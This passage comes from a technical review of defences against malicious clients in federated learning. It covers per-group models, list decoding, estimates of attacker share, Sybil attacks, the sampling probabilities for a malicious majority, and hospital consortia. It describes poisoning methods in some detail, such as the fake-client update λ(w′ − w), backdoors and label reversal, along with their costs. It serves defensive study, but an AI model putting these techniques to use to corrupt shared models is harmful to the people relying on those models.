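Another version, SafeFL-ML, keeps the clients whose loss is no higher than the median, instead of those in the largest group of losses. It also needs an honest majority, because if 60 of 100 clients are malicious, the 50 that the server keeps must include at least ten malicious ones.

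The reported results for SafeFL-ML probably come from a different rule, because they are more accurate than this one allows. With 30 malicious clients among 100, a server that flags 50 clients must wrongly flag at least 20, so it can classify at most 80% correctly. Dou and colleagues report 90% under the trim attack and 91% under the scaling attack. Without an attack they report 94%, although the rule would flag half of the honest clients.

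### Giving each group its own model

*MUDGUARD* avoids the choice by training a separate model for each group. The server clusters the clients with DBSCAN, averages the updates within each group and returns each average only to the clients in that group. If the clustering is right, the malicious clients can spoil only their own model.

This works even in the two worlds where five clients send 1 and five send −1. The clients that sent 1 receive a model that has moved by 1, and the others receive one that has moved by −1, so the honest clients get the result they need whichever group they are in. An honest majority isn't necessary because the server never has to identify the honest group.

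The clustering still has to be accurate. *MUDGUARD* includes a proof that a DBSCAN radius below √2 keeps attackers out of the honest group if honest and malicious updates follow normal distributions. Real attackers' updates don't have to follow any distribution, and attackers whose updates stay close enough to honest ones can join the honest group. The same radius may also exclude some honest clients from the group as outliers. An honest client that lands in a malicious group gets a harmful model and exposes its update, because the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's total. The system adds random noise to the updates to limit this leak.

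Training a separate model for each group also means that clients share less of what they learn. In the kangaroo example, the three clients with kangaroo pictures would train one model and the other seven would train another. Neither model would benefit from the other group's data, even though every client is honest.

In its experiments, *MUDGUARD* was on average about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than federated averaging without an attack, and backdoors succeeded at most about 5% of the time. Training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes of traffic per round, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning. Much of this time and traffic comes from keeping the updates secret from the servers, so a system that only separated the groups would need less of both.

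Returning a model to each group suits clients that take part throughout training and want a model for their own use. It is less useful to a company that wants to put one model on every phone. A phone that didn't take part in training belongs to neither group, so the company has to choose which group's model to give it.

### Returning a short list

List-decodable learning, the approach by Charikar and colleagues described earlier, also postpones the choice. It returns a list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. The smaller the share of honest clients it must allow for, the longer the list. If only 20% are honest, the updates could form five equally large groups, any of which might be the honest one, so the list needs about five answers.

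A list of candidate models can grow quickly when training runs in rounds. If the server keeps two candidates after the first round and splits the clients again for each one, it has four after the second round and 1,024 after the tenth. If it can recognise clients from one round to the next, it can avoid this growth by keeping them in the same groups and training one model per group. This is close to what *MUDGUARD* does, except that here the server keeps all the models as candidates to choose from later.

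Someone still has to make that choice, but it may take very little trusted data. Charikar and colleagues also study how a small verified dataset can help extract a good answer from mostly untrusted data. Suppose one finished model is right 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On 30 clean examples, the worse model has less than a 1% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one. The server needs far fewer examples here than the 5,000 images in the loss-based clustering test because it only has to compare finished models.

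This comparison would not detect a backdoor, because both models might get 90% of the clean examples right and differ only on examples with the attacker's trigger.

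## How likely is a malicious majority in practice?

The need for an honest majority matters less if attackers can rarely outnumber honest clients. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to outnumber them, partly because some consider attackers who break into other people's phones and others consider attackers who register fake clients.

### Taking over real devices

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that attackers could realistically control only a tiny share of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million Android devices to reach the 25% share that leading attack papers allow. They put the practical limit at about 0.01% for attackers who write their own updates, and at 0.1% for those who only corrupt training data, which doesn't require breaking into a device's software.

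They argue that controlling a large share of clients would be expensive. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or build one by compromising a popular app. If the attacker bought phones, a 0.01% share of Gboard would cost about $2.5 million, and outnumbering its existing installations would cost $25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware services and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control a large share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case no defence run by the server would help.

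If 0.01% of clients were malicious, only about one in 200 rounds with 50 clients would include a malicious client, and a malicious majority would be practically impossible. Even so, in Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with plain averaging, a 0.01% share lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. They call this highly robust, which seems too favourable given the ten-point loss on FEMNIST. But they also found that capping the length of updates protected the model as well as more elaborate defences did, and a cap doesn't require the server to decide which clients are malicious.

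Chen and colleagues also stress the cost of hijacking devices and consider 1% to 10% realistic. The two estimates differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Both are judgements about what attackers can afford, not counts of attackers found in deployed systems.

### Registering fake clients

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker doesn't need to hijack anything. Free software can emulate many Android phones on one computer, and each emulated phone can register as a client. These fake clients have no real training data, but the server sends them the shared model, w, and that is enough for an attack. The attacker picks a useless model w′, such as one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

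λ(w′ − w)

where λ is a large number. Every fake update pulls the shared model towards the same useless one, so the pulls add up over many rounds instead of cancelling out. On a dataset of shopping records, adding 10% fake clients lowered accuracy by 32% under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were in each round.

This shows that fake clients can do serious damage, but 10% is far from a majority. To get a majority, an attacker needs more fake clients than there are real ones. That might mean 1,001 emulated phones in a small open system with 1,000 real clients, but it would mean more than a billion for Gboard.

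Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe how an attacker can also combine the two approaches by hijacking a few real clients, training an image generator on their data and giving the generated images to many fake clients. They assume that a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera, costs $1, but that only one in 100 has the target application and its data. Hijacking 200 useful clients therefore costs $20,000, while 200 fake ones cost $200.

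The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with the coordinate-wise median and a malicious share of 20%.

| Hijacked clients | Fake clients | Cost | Best accuracy reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78 |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29 |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49 |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61 |

With the help of one hijacked client, the fake clients did almost as much harm as 200 hijacked clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. None of these attackers relied on outnumbering honest clients. The server sampled 25 clients per round, so malicious clients would have been a majority in fewer than one round in 2,000. The low cost still matters to the size rule, because an attacker who can afford a 20% share at these prices can probably afford 60%.

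Mozaffari and colleagues think each side is right about different systems. Gboard and Siri guard against fake accounts, so attackers would have to hijack real devices and would control less than 1% of clients. Systems built on third-party software, or open to the users of a social network with many fake accounts, could have more than 10% fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts, and argue that a company with millions of them should fix that before it deploys federated learning. The dispute is therefore largely about how well the server checks who its clients are.

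### One participant with many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described this problem before federated learning existed. It distinguishes entities, the actual participants in a network, from identities, the names under which they appear. A server can observe only identities. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents many identities, so counting them no longer gives the number of participants.

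Suppose each honest participant has one identity and each malicious participant has g. Malicious participants hold half of all identities when they make up 1/(1 + g) of all participants. If g is 10, this is about 9%, so the size rule could keep the wrong group even when more than 90% of participants are honest. Douceur gives a more cautious estimate: a system that can tolerate a share φ of malicious identities can tolerate only a share φ/g of malicious participants, which is 5% when φ is one half and g is 10.

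A server could try to limit g by giving each client a task that uses up its resources, such as a computational puzzle. Douceur shows that an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a cheap phone, a computer 50 times as fast can pass as 50 phones. Douceur also shows that the server must test everyone at once, because otherwise an attacker can pass the test under one name and then reuse the same computer for the next. Letting accepted clients vouch for new ones doesn't help either, because once attackers have enough accepted identities to supply the required vouchers, they can admit as many more as they like.

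Douceur concludes that large systems need a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that someone must still make sure each participant gets only one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for a large system. The authority must also revoke lost and stolen identities.

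Phones offer a partial substitute. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes how a server can check a chain of certificates for a cryptographic key stored in a phone's hardware. On many devices with Android 7.0 or later, the chain ends in a certificate signed with a Google key. An ordinary emulator has no such hardware, so an app that requires this check forces attackers to obtain real phones. Each extra client then costs something like Shejwalkar and colleagues' $25 instead of almost nothing. The check doesn't stop one person from using 100 phones or show that a phone's training data are correct.

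*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) takes the idea further by having clients prove to the server that they ran the proper training procedure. This would make it much harder for a client to fabricate an update, but a client that trained properly on mislabelled examples would still pass.

### The majority in each round

Most large systems sample a few clients per round, and the size rule compares only those clients' updates. A round can therefore lack an honest majority even when the population has a clear one.

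Suppose that M of the N clients in the population are malicious and the server samples n of them at random. The chance that exactly k of the sampled clients are malicious follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the samples with k malicious and n − k honest clients and divides by the number of all possible samples. Adding up P(k) for every k above n/2 gives the chance of a malicious majority, P. If the server draws a new sample each time, the chance of at least one such round in T rounds is

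1 − (1 − P)ᵀ

*FedVal* (2023) uses this second formula to estimate how often the malicious share in a round would exceed the limit of a defence that can withstand 40%.

The table applies both formulas to a server that samples ten of 100 clients.

| Malicious clients among 100 | Exactly 5 in the sample | At least 6 in the sample | At least 6, at least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.003% | 2% |
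| 20 | 2.2% | 0.39% | 86% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 3.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 20.8% | 15.4% | over 99.9% |

With 40 malicious clients out of 100, 15.4% of rounds have a malicious majority and another 20.8% are tied, so honest clients lack a majority in more than a third of rounds. With 20, the server should still expect about two rounds in 500 to have a malicious majority, and the damage from such a round can last well beyond it. At 10%, the upper end of Chen and colleagues' range, the chance of a malicious majority at some point in the run is about 2%. At the lower end, 1%, the chance is zero, because the only malicious client can't outnumber the other nine clients in a round.

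Chen and colleagues use the same setting to argue that sampling protects the server. They calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round (the exact formula gives 69). This is a good objection to experiments that put a fixed number of attackers in every round, but an attacker doesn't need to succeed in every round. With only 20 malicious clients, about 11% of rounds would include at least four of them.

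Li and colleagues had all 20 clients take part in every round of their experiments because all the rules they tested assume that fewer than half of each round's updates are malicious, and random sampling would sometimes violate this. *FedNIA* (2025) also assumes full participation, for simplicity. Results from full participation don't carry over directly to a server that samples a few phones at a time, even if the malicious share of the population is the same.

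### Larger samples and missing clients

A larger sample is more likely to resemble the population. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how large it must be to keep an honest majority in every one of T rounds. If q is the malicious share of the population and δ is the acceptable chance of failure over the whole run, their condition works out as a sample of

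2 ln(4T/δ) / ln(1/(4q(1 − q))) + 2

clients, with the fraction rounded up. The number of rounds has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. The malicious share matters far more, because the denominator shrinks to zero as q approaches one half. For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Malicious share of the population | Sufficient sample size |
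|---|---|
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

If the population is smaller than the required sample, the server has to include every client. The sample sizes from the formula are sufficient but not always necessary. Allouah and colleagues tested a version of the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients among 150. They found that training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the size the formula gives for a 20% malicious share. A two-group split would probably need a larger sample, since a bare honest majority leaves no room for sorting errors.

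Large phone systems can meet these requirements fairly easily. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reports that a few hundred devices per round are enough for most models. If 40% of a very large population of phones were malicious, a sample of 300 would have a malicious majority in about 0.02% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds would be about 9%. If 20% were malicious, the risk would be negligible.

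These calculations assume that every sampled client replies. In Google's system, between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out on average, so the server typically selected 130% of the devices it needed and could ignore the slowest. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that dropouts don't affect robustness because they affect honest and malicious clients equally. That may be true of hijacked phones, but an attacker's own machines can be faster and more reliable. Suppose the server selects 130 clients, 52 of them malicious, and uses the first 100 replies. If all the malicious clients reply in time, they supply 52% of the updates, although they were only 40% of the selected clients.

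Chen and colleagues also point out that some attacks risk missing the deadline because they need extra computation or have to wait for honest clients' updates. Cao and Gong's attack has neither problem, because a fake client only has to subtract one model from another and scale the result.

Attackers can be overrepresented among the available clients before the server selects any. Real phones are more likely to take part at night, when they are more likely to be idle and charging, whereas an emulated phone can be available all day. Suppose each of a million real phones is available 5% of the time. An attacker with 50,000 fake clients that are always available would match the 50,000 real phones available on average, despite controlling less than 5% of all registered clients. The server can counter this by limiting how often each client takes part, provided it can stop the attacker from registering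 new ones.

### A consortium of ten institutions

In a consortium of ten hospitals or banks, all the members normally take part in every round, so there is no risk of sampling a malicious majority. But five malicious members are enough for a tie and six for a majority. If four are malicious and three honest members are offline for a round, the attackers send four of the seven updates.

The main protection is that the members know one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks with crafted updates unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. *XFED* (2026) likewise argues that large-scale collusion is impractical in practice, especially among institutions. Hospitals that are paying to build a shared model also have little apparent reason to conspire to ruin it.

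The member institutions wouldn't have to conspire if one outsider could compromise several of them. Suppose each of the ten members has a 5% chance of being compromised. If these events are independent, the chance that five or more are compromised is about one in 16,000. If five members run the same vulnerable software, so that any attack that compromises one compromises all five, the chance is at least 5%. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to the risk unless their systems are also separate.

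Checking identities still rules out the easiest attack, which is to add fake participants. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals that train a model to predict deaths in hospital, and added between two and 15 fake ones. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean worked while the fake hospitals were a minority. All three failed when ten fake hospitals, half of all participants, trained on real records with reversed labels.

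Tertulino and colleagues then had the server accept updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted body, such as a licensing board. The model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the participants were fake. The number of fake participants makes no difference in this design because the server never aggregates their updates. To get fake participants accepted, an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt the body issuing the credentials.

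A real hospital with valid credentials can still send harmful updates. When the one or two largest hospitals reversed their own labels, the identity check followed by the median protected the model, but the check with plain averaging did not. The tests included at most two such hospitals out of ten, so they don't show what would happen if nearly half were malicious.

The size rule also does not depend on how much data each institution has. In one of the simulated federations, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest had 105,576, but each would count once. Even if no one acted maliciously, six small hospitals with similar patients could outvote four large ones that held most of the records.

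When a consortium's members split five against five, no one can tell from the updates which five are honest. But each update can be traced to the member that sent it, so the members can pause training and have someone inspect the data and software at each site, an option that a phone system lacks.
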